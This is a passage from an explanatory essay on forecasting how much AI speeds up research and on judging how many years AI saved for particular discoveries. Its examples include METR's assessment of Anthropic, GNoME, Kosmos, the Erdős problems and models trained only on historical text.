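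Both statements could be true. AI can speed up several stages a lot while computing power limits the speed of the whole process, as Amdahl's law describes, and things may have changed between the report and the interview. Four releases in five weeks are also better evidence of output than of progress, since a company can build several products from one advance. The report's finding deserves more weight because it rests on a stated assessment of the whole process, while "a major factor" comes with no number or baseline. Neither source is disinterested, though, because a safety report that found rapid self-improvement would invite demands for restrictions, and an interview with a financial newspaper is a chance to impress investors.

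METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The assessment followed eleven weeks of work with the company's internal data and about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the main benchmark estimate was 1.9 times the old rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. It also reports that other choices of method gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4.

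METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace doubled, then without AI it would have risen to only 1.2 times the old pace, so AI multiplied it by about 1.7. If the pace rose by the estimated factor of 1.4 instead, AI multiplied it by about 1.3. Readers can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

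The blogger nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trains to work through problems at length. Anthropic's rate of improvement rose by a similar factor in late 2025, perhaps only because it got the same one-time benefit a year later. METR itself thinks causes other than AI help probably contributed to the late 2025 speedup. The next year should help separate the two explanations. If a one-time change in training was the cause, the new pace should hold steady, but if AI's help was the cause, the pace should rise again as the models improve.

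The most dramatic figure comes from OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which Pachocki (2026) published in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before any later training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to this record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. Nine months of progress at the new rate would have taken more than five years at the old one.

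But the old rate is a poor baseline. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had nearly the same pretraining loss, although the later model was far more capable. Most progress in those years came from later stages of training, which this loss doesn't capture. The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. If so, the loss would have dropped sharply even without help from AI. Mowshowitz also mentions, but doubts, Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement.

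Broader measures of what models can do show no matching break. On 5 December METR researchers suggested that this is because models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs, an explanation that Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes as a hypothesis. Loss measures only how well a model predicts the next piece of text, so a model can improve greatly on it and less on long tasks. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and wrote that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

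The evidence suggests that AI has made AI research somewhat faster, probably less than twofold so far and certainly not sevenfold. AI has sped up coding much more, and Kwa, a METR researcher, has modelled why. If other work is a strict bottleneck and took half of researchers' time before AI, even instant coding can at most double the amount of useful code. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Kwa's colleagues disagree about the assumptions, and that METR's team at Anthropic found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration within a year.

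### Matching the forecast to the bottleneck

A forecaster should begin by listing the steps that remain before a discovery counts as made, and asking what each one is waiting for.

| Kind of problem | What takes the time | How to include AI |
|---|---|---|
| Theorems, algorithms, much theoretical physics | Reasoning, computing | Multiply the hazard rate from today |
| Predictions from existing data, such as protein shapes | Good data, computing | Multiply the hazard rate only once the data exist |
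| New AI methods | Computing for experiments, judgement | Use a modest multiple with a wide range |
| New materials and catalysts | Making and testing samples | Raise the chance that each test succeeds |
| Drugs | Patients, follow-up, approval | Set an earliest date, then raise the chance of success |
| Fusion plants, large detectors | Construction, permits, money | Set an earliest date and change it only if building speeds up |

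The row on existing data covers a bottleneck that people often overlook. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the clearest breakthroughs so far had clustered in fields with strong data infrastructure, such as structural biology and materials science. AlphaFold learned from protein structures that scientists had spent decades determining by experiment. A field without such a collection may need years of measurement before AI can do anything similar.

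The earliest date a drug could reach the market can affect a forecast more than any assumption about AI. Suppose a disease has no candidate drug in human trials in December 2026. Even if AI designed a perfect molecule that month and it could go straight into human trials, the usual eight years of trials and approval would bring it to market at the end of 2034. The forecast probability of a drug by 2032 should therefore stay close to zero unless a regulator or funder is likely to shorten the trials, as happened with COVID-19 vaccines. AI can raise the probability for 2040 much more, because it would have had several years to supply better candidates.

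Often nobody knows which step will be the slowest. The forecaster should estimate the probability of a solution in each case and average those probabilities, not the speed-ups. Suppose a problem in materials science has a hazard rate of 2.5% a year without AI. There is a 50% chance that it mainly needs computing, in which case AI multiplies the rate by ten, and a 50% chance that it depends on slow laboratory work that AI doesn't affect. The chance of a solution within ten years is 92% in the first case and 22% in the second, for an average of 57%. Averaging the two speed-ups instead would give a factor of 5.5 and a 75% chance of a solution.

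## After a discovery, how can anyone judge how many years AI saved?

Companies and scientists often describe AI's contributions in years of work. Three well-known claims are that one system found 800 years' worth of new crystals, that AlphaFold did a billion years of doctoral research, and that a system called Kosmos does six months of research in a day. Each number comes from a simple calculation or a small poll, and none is an estimate of how much later a discovery would have come without AI.

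### Where the numbers come from

In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that GNoME, a neural network that predicts which crystals are stable, had found 2.2 million new ones. Merchant and Cubuk (2023), in *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*, called this "equivalent to nearly 800 years’ worth of knowledge". They didn't show how they calculated this, but they said other computer methods had found 28,000 materials over the previous decade. At that pace, finding 2.2 million would take 786 years.

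However, the two counts don't match. The 2.2 million crystals looked stable when compared with those already known, but only about 380,000 still did when also compared with one another. By the stricter standard, the number of known stable crystals rose from 48,000 to 421,000. That increase would have taken 133 years at the old pace, and even that estimate holds only if other methods would have stopped improving in 2023.

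Many of the crystals may also be less new than they seem. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, found "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once novel, credible and useful. They picked ten entries at random from the database of 384,870 stable structures and matched every one to a known structure. The entries usually looked new because GNoME's calculations assume a temperature of absolute zero, where similar metal atoms settle into separate, orderly positions. In a real furnace the atoms would mix, and the "new" crystal would be a variant of an old one. About 11% of the entries in the database contain highly radioactive elements such as actinium, which have few practical uses in materials.

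With ten matches out of ten, the 95% interval for the share of the database with known structures is 69% to 100%. If the share is 69%, only 41 of the 133 years remain. A new composition in a familiar structure can still be useful, and Cheetham and Seshadri thought the method promising. But predicting a crystal is only the first step. Smit and Garcia (2026) argue in *The data-only illusion in materials discovery* that turning predictions into real materials takes deep chemical insight as well as AI.

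Demis Hassabis made the claim about AlphaFold in a talk reported in the University of Cambridge's *Driving scientific discovery with AI*, describing its 200 million predicted structures as "a billion years of PhD time done in one year". That is five years per protein, roughly the length of a doctorate. Nobody would have put those years into the work, just as nobody would have spent the $20 trillion that crystallography would have cost.

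The Kosmos figure is the only one of the three that comes from asking scientists. Edison Scientific, a company spun out of the non-profit FutureHouse, released Kosmos in November 2025. It takes a dataset and a research goal, then searches the literature and analyses the data for up to 12 hours. Rodriques and Hinks (2025), in *Kosmos*, report that seven scientists who had received its results estimated how long they would have needed to reach the same conclusions. The average was 6.14 months, but with so few answers the 95% interval is wide, from about 3.8 to 8.4 months.

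Rodriques and Hinks called such estimates "intrinsically suspect" and offered two checks, both of which gave about four months. For one, they estimated how long a person would need to do the work of a Kosmos run. An average run reads 1,500 papers and carries out 166 data analyses (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025, *Kosmos*). At 15 minutes per paper and two hours per analysis, that comes to 707 hours, or 4.1 months of full-time work. But a specialist would already know much of the literature and skip many of the analyses. The measure also counts wasted work as time saved, and Rodriques and Hinks admit that Kosmos often pursues results that are statistically significant but scientifically irrelevant.

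In the other, better check, Kosmos reproduced three findings that had each taken people about four months. One had appeared online before the training data of Kosmos's models ended, so the models could have learned it in training. For another, scientists had cooled the mice, collected their brains and measured the chemicals in them before Kosmos received the data, so the comparison covers the analysis but not the experiment.

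AI also saves less time if someone has to find its mistakes. Independent scientists checked 102 statements from three Kosmos reports and judged 79.4% of them accurate. They judged 57.9% accurate among the statements that combined several results into an interpretation. These are often the statements scientists most want, and they are probably the slowest to check.

### Six months of labour, five different advances

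Even a perfect estimate of the labour AI saved wouldn't show how many years earlier the discovery came. In each of these invented cases, AI does an analysis that would have taken one person six months.

| What would have happened without AI | Advance |
|---|---|
| One researcher would have started at once | 6 months |
| Six researchers would have divided the work evenly | 1 month |
| A student would have done it while waiting a year for mice to age | None |
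| A rival was about to publish the same result | Almost none |
| Nobody would have thought of it for 20 years | 20.5 years |

The years of labour AI saves can therefore be far more or far fewer than the years by which it brings a discovery forward. In biomedicine they are usually more, because so much of the time is spent waiting. Blekhman notes that a grant takes 12 to 18 months from application to award, and that breeding mice with the right genes takes many months more.

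It can also be hard to tell which part of a project saved the time. Blekhman describes Capable, a start-up that says it can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system designs drugs. The company also built its own animal facility, obtained approval for its protocols in advance and kept vets on standby, so it would be wrong to credit AI with all the time saved.

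### Was the discovery new?

AI can't have brought forward a discovery that people had already made, so anyone estimating the years saved needs to search for earlier work first. The Erdős problems show how easily people skip this step.

In October 2025 the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney asked ChatGPT about Erdős problem 339, which seemed too easy to still be open. ChatGPT pointed him to a published solution. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* recounts that Sawhney and Mark Sellke of OpenAI then used it to find lost solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11. Kevin Weil announced these results on social media as solutions to unsolved problems. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the Erdős problems website, objected that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and Weil deleted the post.

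It happened again two months later, on Christmas morning, when Kevin Barreto, a student, posted a solution to problem 333. He and Liam Price believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved on its own. Within hours another user found that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* quotes Barreto as calling the experience "gut-wrenching", since he had made the same mistake before. By 4 January the pair had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier proof.

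An AI's proof may not be new even if nobody can find an earlier one. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind went through 700 problems marked as open, solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine others. Suppose, based on those 13 problems, that an AI solution to any obscure problem has a 9 in 13 chance of being old before any search, and that a careful search finds 80% of existing proofs. If the search finds nothing, there is still a 31% chance that someone had already solved the problem. The risk is much lower for famous problems, because mathematicians would have noticed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

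Terence Tao started a public page that tracks AI's contributions to these problems. It lists solutions that AI produced alone in a separate category from joint work, literature searches and translations of known proofs into Lean, and it marks cases where someone later found an earlier proof. Tao warns on the page that the problems vary enormously in difficulty, that "open" may mean only that nobody has searched properly, and that a mistake in a problem's wording can make it trivial. He also warns that people rarely report failures, so the page can't be used to calculate a success rate.

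These warnings apply to counts of solved problems. From the start of 2024 to August 2025, before AI played much part, 111 problems on Bloom's site changed from open to solved, or about 5.6 a month. In roughly four months from October 2025, AI helped move about 100 more, or about 25 a month. The second rate is more than four times the first, but according to Scientific American most of AI's help was literature search. Some of the earlier 111 were rediscoveries too. Both rates measure how fast people updated a website, which is only indirect evidence of how fast anyone proved theorems.

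### Asking a panel

If the discovery is new, the most direct method is to ask specialists when people would have made it without AI. A single date doesn't show how uncertain a specialist is, so each should give the probability of discovery within several periods. Suppose a panel's average answer is 10% within two years, 25% within five, 40% within ten, 60% within 20 and 80% within 50. The median time saved is then about 15 years, but the mean isn't meaningful because people might never have made the discovery. These probabilities are more useful than the yes-or-no vote in LEAP's Millennium question.

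The main flaw is hindsight. Someone who has just read a proof knows which ideas work, so steps that were not obvious for decades can look obvious. An AI company could reduce this bias by consulting specialists before it announces a result. But asking about a single problem would hint strongly that it had been solved, so the company should include it in a list of, say, 20 problems that look equally hard.

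Nobody can check the panel's dates, but an organiser could test its judgement with forgotten proofs. Suppose an obscure paper solved one of Erdős's problems six years after he posed it. The organiser could describe the problem to specialists who don't know about the paper and ask how long people would have taken to solve it. A panel that guesses 40 years for many such problems probably also overestimates how many years AI saved. Most forgotten problems are minor, though, so a good result would be weaker evidence that the panel judges famous conjectures well.

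### Looking for rivals

The work of rival researchers provides more concrete evidence. In DeepMind's announcement of GNoME, Merchant and Cubuk report that outside laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted crystals. They reasonably present this as proof that the predictions are accurate. But it also means that GNoME didn't get those crystals made any earlier, since the laboratories made them without it.

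Rivals are often hard to see because they may keep quiet until they have finished, and many give up once somebody else has won. Noga Alon of Princeton, who had solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he had stopped working on them because "there is no point anymore". If good mathematicians leave a field to AI, their later lack of results is no evidence of what they would have achieved without it. The useful evidence is drafts, grant applications, talks and emails from before the announcement. Masullo's unfinished manuscript on the Riemann hypothesis is valuable for this reason.

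When no one else was pursuing a result, the reason can help in judging how many years AI saved. Mathematicians generally believed Erdős's unit distance conjecture, so few of them would have been looking for the counterexample that OpenAI's model found in May 2026. This suggests that the model saved more time than the difficulty of the argument alone would imply. Within weeks people had improved the result, and a group that included Bloom had used related methods to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture. Mathematicians had the ability to find such a counterexample but had lacked a reason to look for one.

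### Using the record of old problems

When there are no visible rivals, a survival curve gives a default estimate of the years saved. With a constant hazard rate, the median remaining wait for a famous conjecture is 117 years, whether it has been open for ten years or two hundred. AI would then be credited with saving a median of 117 years on any such conjecture it proves, which is hard to believe.

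Differences in difficulty change the answer in opposite directions. Suppose half of all new conjectures have a hazard rate of 2% a year and the other half 0.3%. The median wait for a new conjecture is 78 years. After a century, most of the easier ones have been solved, and a conjecture still open has a median remaining wait of 178 years.

But AI is more likely to solve easier problems, so its success is evidence that a problem was easier than it looked. A curve fitted to all conjectures therefore tends to exaggerate how many years AI saved on the ones it solved. In an invented example where AI can prove 30% of the easier conjectures and 3% of the harder ones, nearly two thirds of the century-old conjectures it proves come from the easier group. The median wait without AI is 58 years for those it proves, compared with 178 years for all century-old conjectures. The exaggeration is smaller if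 the problems that are hard for AI differ from those that are hard for people.

### Repeating the work without the AI

A laboratory could also give the same question and data to a second team that has no AI and hasn't seen the answer. This gives a measurement rather than an estimate, but only for work short enough to repeat. No one would fund ten mathematicians for 30 years to prove a theorem that already has a proof. The second team also has the advantage of knowing that somebody considers the question worth the effort, and recognizing this is often a large part of making a discovery.

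The reverse experiment is easier, because people can set AI a problem they have already solved. In February 2026, a project called First Proof tested AI on ten problems whose solutions the 11 mathematicians involved hadn't published. AI users had a week, less time than two mathematicians had taken to solve one of the problems. Daniel Litt looked over many of the early answers and thought most were wrong, though a few might be correct. One solution wasn't entirely secret, because a partial proof turned up in an archived copy of one of the mathematicians' personal websites. Tests like this compare working times well but can't measure how much earlier AI makes a discovery happen.

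Replacing the AI with an older model is easier than removing it. If the older model fails at the same task with the same prompts and budget, the newer one has added something. This comparison fits a baseline of AI frozen at a stated date, but it doesn't show when the discovery would have happened without any AI.

### Models that know only the past

Hassabis has proposed a more ambitious test, in which a model is trained only on texts from before 1911 to see whether it can discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The date of the human discovery is already known, so nobody has to guess it. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) notes that the Machina Mirabilis project recently attempted a test of this kind. The paper also suggests testing AI in artificial worlds with hidden laws. If AI could find simple theories there and rediscover old ones, but still found nothing comparable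 in real physics, the remaining theories might be too complicated or too hard to test.

So far, models trained on historical text are weak, and later information still leaks into their training. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model with 13 billion parameters trained on English text from before 1931. They propose testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions, including the helicopter, patented in 1935, and Turing's 1936 account of a universal computing machine. For now, talkie can write one-line computer programs after seeing examples, which is impressive for a model trained on text that predates computers but far from inventing them. Poor transcription is part of the difficulty, since models trained on ordinary machine scans of old pages learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions.

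Leaks are the more serious problem, because a single modern footnote can reveal a discovery. An earlier version of talkie could name Roosevelt as president in 1936, and the current one contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for leaks systematically by testing models on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. If a model can recall events from after its cutoff, its training data included later text. A clean result on famous events doesn't rule out leaks in physics, where the leak might be one equation in a reprinted textbook.

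Other researchers use current models and test them on papers published after the training data ended. The results conflict:

- Chen, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstruction*, gave models only the earlier literature that a paper cited and asked for five ideas. Across 643 papers, single models matched the paper's real idea in 3.4% to 15.0% of tries, depending on the model and field. Four models that reviewed one another's ideas and selected the best reached 36.0%. On papers that first appeared after every model's cutoff, they still reached 31.1%.
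- *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) describes a pilot in astronomy that moved the cutoff from year to year. One method's success rate was about the same on both sides of the model's training boundary, at 14.7% on the earlier side. But its questions were very broad, and it takes little memory or insight to ask a broad question about a busy topic.
- *InquiTree* (2026) reports that AI agents did worse on papers published after their cutoffs, which suggests that some of their apparent skill was memory. The test used only 30 papers.

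The 31.1% is the most encouraging of these figures, but, as in *PreScience*, the models were given a reading list that no real forecaster would have. AI models also judged the matches, some consistently more leniently than others. The references ran up to publication, so a match shows that AI could have produced the idea at about the same time as the researchers did. To test whether it could have done so years earlier, Chen and colleagues could remove the references from the last one, three and then five years before publication and see when the models begin to fail.

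The same logic limits what Hassabis's test could show. If a model with a 1911 cutoff produced general relativity, that would mean AI could have brought the theory forward by up to four years. Astronomers would still have needed to check it against the bending of starlight, which they did during an eclipse in 1919. And when AI makes a discovery first, no model can establish when people would have made it.

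### The repeats around a known enzyme

In biology, people often disagree about what the discovery was before they ask how many years AI saved. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had set up a molecular biology laboratory and that its AI had made a first discovery there. Claude agents read the literature and propose hypotheses, and human scientists test them in experiments. MIT Technology Review's *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* (2026) reports that a system of 950 agents searched libraries of DNA sequences for 21 hours and picked out a pattern of repeats around a known enzyme. Anthropic said nobody had described this pattern before, and compared it to the one that led to the gene-editing technology CRISPR.

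Some biologists were angry. One wrote in a widely shared post that finding clusters of strange genes and repeats is often the easy part, and the head of the drug company Eli Lilly later endorsed the criticism. Critics also pointed to earlier research and accused Anthropic of exaggeration. A broader objection was that AI companies present their systems as discoverers, when AI is a tool like the microscope, and new knowledge comes from many people working together with a growing set of such tools.

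The comparison with a microscope is not quite fair, because a microscope can't read papers or propose hypotheses, but the critics are right about the size of the finding. Researchers noticed the original CRISPR repeats in 1987, and it took 25 more years to understand them and turn them into a gene-editing tool. If Claude noticed its pattern three years before a person would have, and the later steps take as long as they did for CRISPR, any resulting technology will arrive at most three years earlier because of AI. If the pattern has no use, no technology will follow. The finding is not yet a breakthrough by the definition used for forecasts.

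Credit would be easier to assign if Anthropic divided the work into steps. People built the DNA libraries, identified the enzyme and did the laboratory tests. The agents narrowed millions of sequences down to one pattern worth testing, which is valuable because a laboratory can test only a few. Biologists have long used ordinary software to search DNA for repeats, so an obvious test is to run such software on the same libraries and ask a specialist to go through the results. The agents saved perhaps a few weeks if the pattern appears near the top of the list, and probably much more if it is the 40,000th entry.

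### What laboratories would have to publish

All these methods need records that companies rarely release. For example, Leech and colleagues report that only ten proofs in OpenAI's October 2026 mathematics release came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts, and the rest came with neither. For those, readers can check the theorem but can't tell how it came about.

| Record | What judges could work out from it |
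|---|---|
| Prompts, with dates and model versions | How much of the idea people supplied, and whether an older model could have done it |
| All attempts, including failures | How often the system succeeds, and on what kinds of problem |
| Computing and staff costs | Whether others could have afforded the same search earlier |
| A log of human decisions | Who chose the problem, dropped bad approaches and did the experiments |
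| The search for earlier and rival work | Whether the result is new, and how close others were |

Small changes in prompting can help a model solve a problem it otherwise would not. Barreto found that GPT-5.2 made little progress if he told it that a problem was unsolved, so he learned to present the problem as easier than it was. Price repeatedly had fresh copies of the chatbot check each solution until one seemed to work. Neither gave the model a mathematical idea, but someone who only pasted in the problem might have got nothing. Judges could use a log to distinguish this kind of help from a mathematical plan like the one Alpöge gave Claude for the Riemann hypothesis.

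Any estimate of the time AI saved has to subtract the time spent on its false leads. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, consider statements that a model has never seen and that the evidence makes plausible but doesn't settle. If a share γ of the model's guesses of this kind are true, it should produce γ/(1 − γ) discoveries for each false claim. At γ = 1/10, that is one discovery for every nine false claims. A laboratory that publishes only its discoveries hides the work of rejecting the rest. In mathematics, Lean can reject false claims quickly, but in biology each one may take weeks at the bench.

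The cost of each solution also depends on how many attempts fail. In May 2026 a Google DeepMind team reported that its agent had solved 9 of 353 Erdős problems at a few hundred dollars per problem. If that means $300 for each problem attempted, each solution cost about $12,000, which is still cheap but about 40 times the cost per attempt.

Companies have reasons to keep some of this secret, since prompts and logs can reveal how an unreleased model works. They could show the full record to outside reviewers, as Anthropic did when METR examined its internal research, and publish the withheld parts when they release the model. Once the prompts are public, anyone can run them on older systems. If a model from January 2026 could have proved an October theorem with the October prompt, then someone's decision to ask for the proof brought the theorem forward.
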